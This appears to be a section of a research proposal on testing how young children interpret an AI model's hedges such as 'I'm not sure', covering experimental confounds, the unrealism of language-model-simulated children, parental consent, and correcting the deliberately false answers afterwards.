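**Children may think the assistant secretly knows.** A child could decide that the assistant knows what the animal is and is only pretending to be unsure, as a teacher might. Some children in Birch and colleagues' pilot tests similarly thought a confident woman must have peeked. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* suggests why this is hard to prevent. Children infer that speakers are knowledgeable just from hearing them make informative claims that nobody has verified. At the end, the researcher should ask each child whether the assistant really knew the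 answers, and report results separately for those who thought it did.

**Children may want to please the researcher.** St. Pierre, White and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Truth*, tested this with 144 children aged 5 to 7. Shown five Russian dolls and asked which was heaviest, every child pointed to the biggest. The experimenter then falsely claimed that the smallest was the heaviest, and when asked again, 87% of the children pointed to the smallest. She left the room for a minute, and 86 children picked up the smallest doll and at least one other. When she came back and asked again, about a third of those 86 still pointed to the smallest.

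These children had felt the difference in weight, so many were probably being polite. A researcher who recorded only their final answers would have thought they still believed the claim. In the poster task, children should therefore deal with the cards alone while a camera records them. An adult who doesn't know which version each child used should question them afterwards.

Children were also more likely to test the experimenter's claim when she had a local accent (72%) than when she had a foreign one (48%). If one researcher ran most of the sessions with the random version, that researcher's effect on the children could be mistaken for an effect of the hedges. Every researcher should therefore run all three versions equally often, and the assistant should have the same voice in each.

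**One session may not show how children respond to hedges after a month of use.** *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of children using chatbots, most of which involved a single session or a few short ones. Hedges might have a strong effect on the first day because they are new, then little effect once children have heard many of them. The effect could also grow as children discover that hedged answers are often wrong. To find out which happens, researchers could give some of the children the assistant for several weeks and then repeat the poster task with new animals.

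**Simulated children don't behave like real ones.** Developers could save time by testing with language models that play children. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared six such models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 on a reading test. The pupils got 69% of the questions right, while the models got between 96% and 99%, even though their instructions said that the student might not always answer correctly. More capable models were generally less realistic, and random guessing matched the spread of the pupils' scores better than any of the models did.

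Limiting how much of the text a model could remember narrowed the gap, but the test measured only reading, and a model that reads like a ten-year-old may not decide what to believe the way a ten-year-old does. If a simulated child notices every "might", the developer will conclude that the hedges work, even if real children miss them.

Simulated children are better suited to safety testing. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) uses them to see how chatbots respond to children of different ages, without exposing real children to attempts to provoke harmful answers. A developer could similarly use them to check that the assistant still hedges when a question is short or badly spelled, but only tests with real children can show how children interpret those hedges.

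### Consent and correcting the false answers

Researchers in this study deliberately tell children things that aren't true, so the falsehoods should be harmless, such as the wrong name for a fish. Nothing in the study should concern food, medicine or danger.

Parents should give written consent after learning that some answers will be false and that a camera will record their child alone. Researchers should also explain the study to the children in words they understand, ask for their agreement, and let them stop without losing the promised game. Ragone and colleagues obtained consent from parents and agreement from children, and recorded only sound while the children talked to ChatGPT. The poster task requires images, but the camera can be pointed at the table to leave out the child's face.

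The researcher can't say beforehand which answers are wrong, but can honestly tell every child that the assistant sometimes makes mistakes. This blanket warning might lower acceptance a little in all three versions, but it probably wouldn't change much at this age, since nearly all the eight-year-olds in Astor and colleagues' study already believed it.

Liu and colleagues planned to tell children after the game that an AI's suggestions may need checking, but this general advice wouldn't correct a particular false fact. In the poster study, the researcher should go through all eight cards with the child, replace the wrong ones and restore any right ones the child rejected. The researcher should also explain that the mistakes were planned, so that a child who believed them doesn't feel foolish. Parents should get a list of the false facts and the right answers, and the researcher could make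 a short call a week later to check whether the child remembers the corrections.

Children who used the random version have just spent half an hour with an assistant that said "I'm not sure" at random. They should also hear that when people say it, it's usually a good reason to check.
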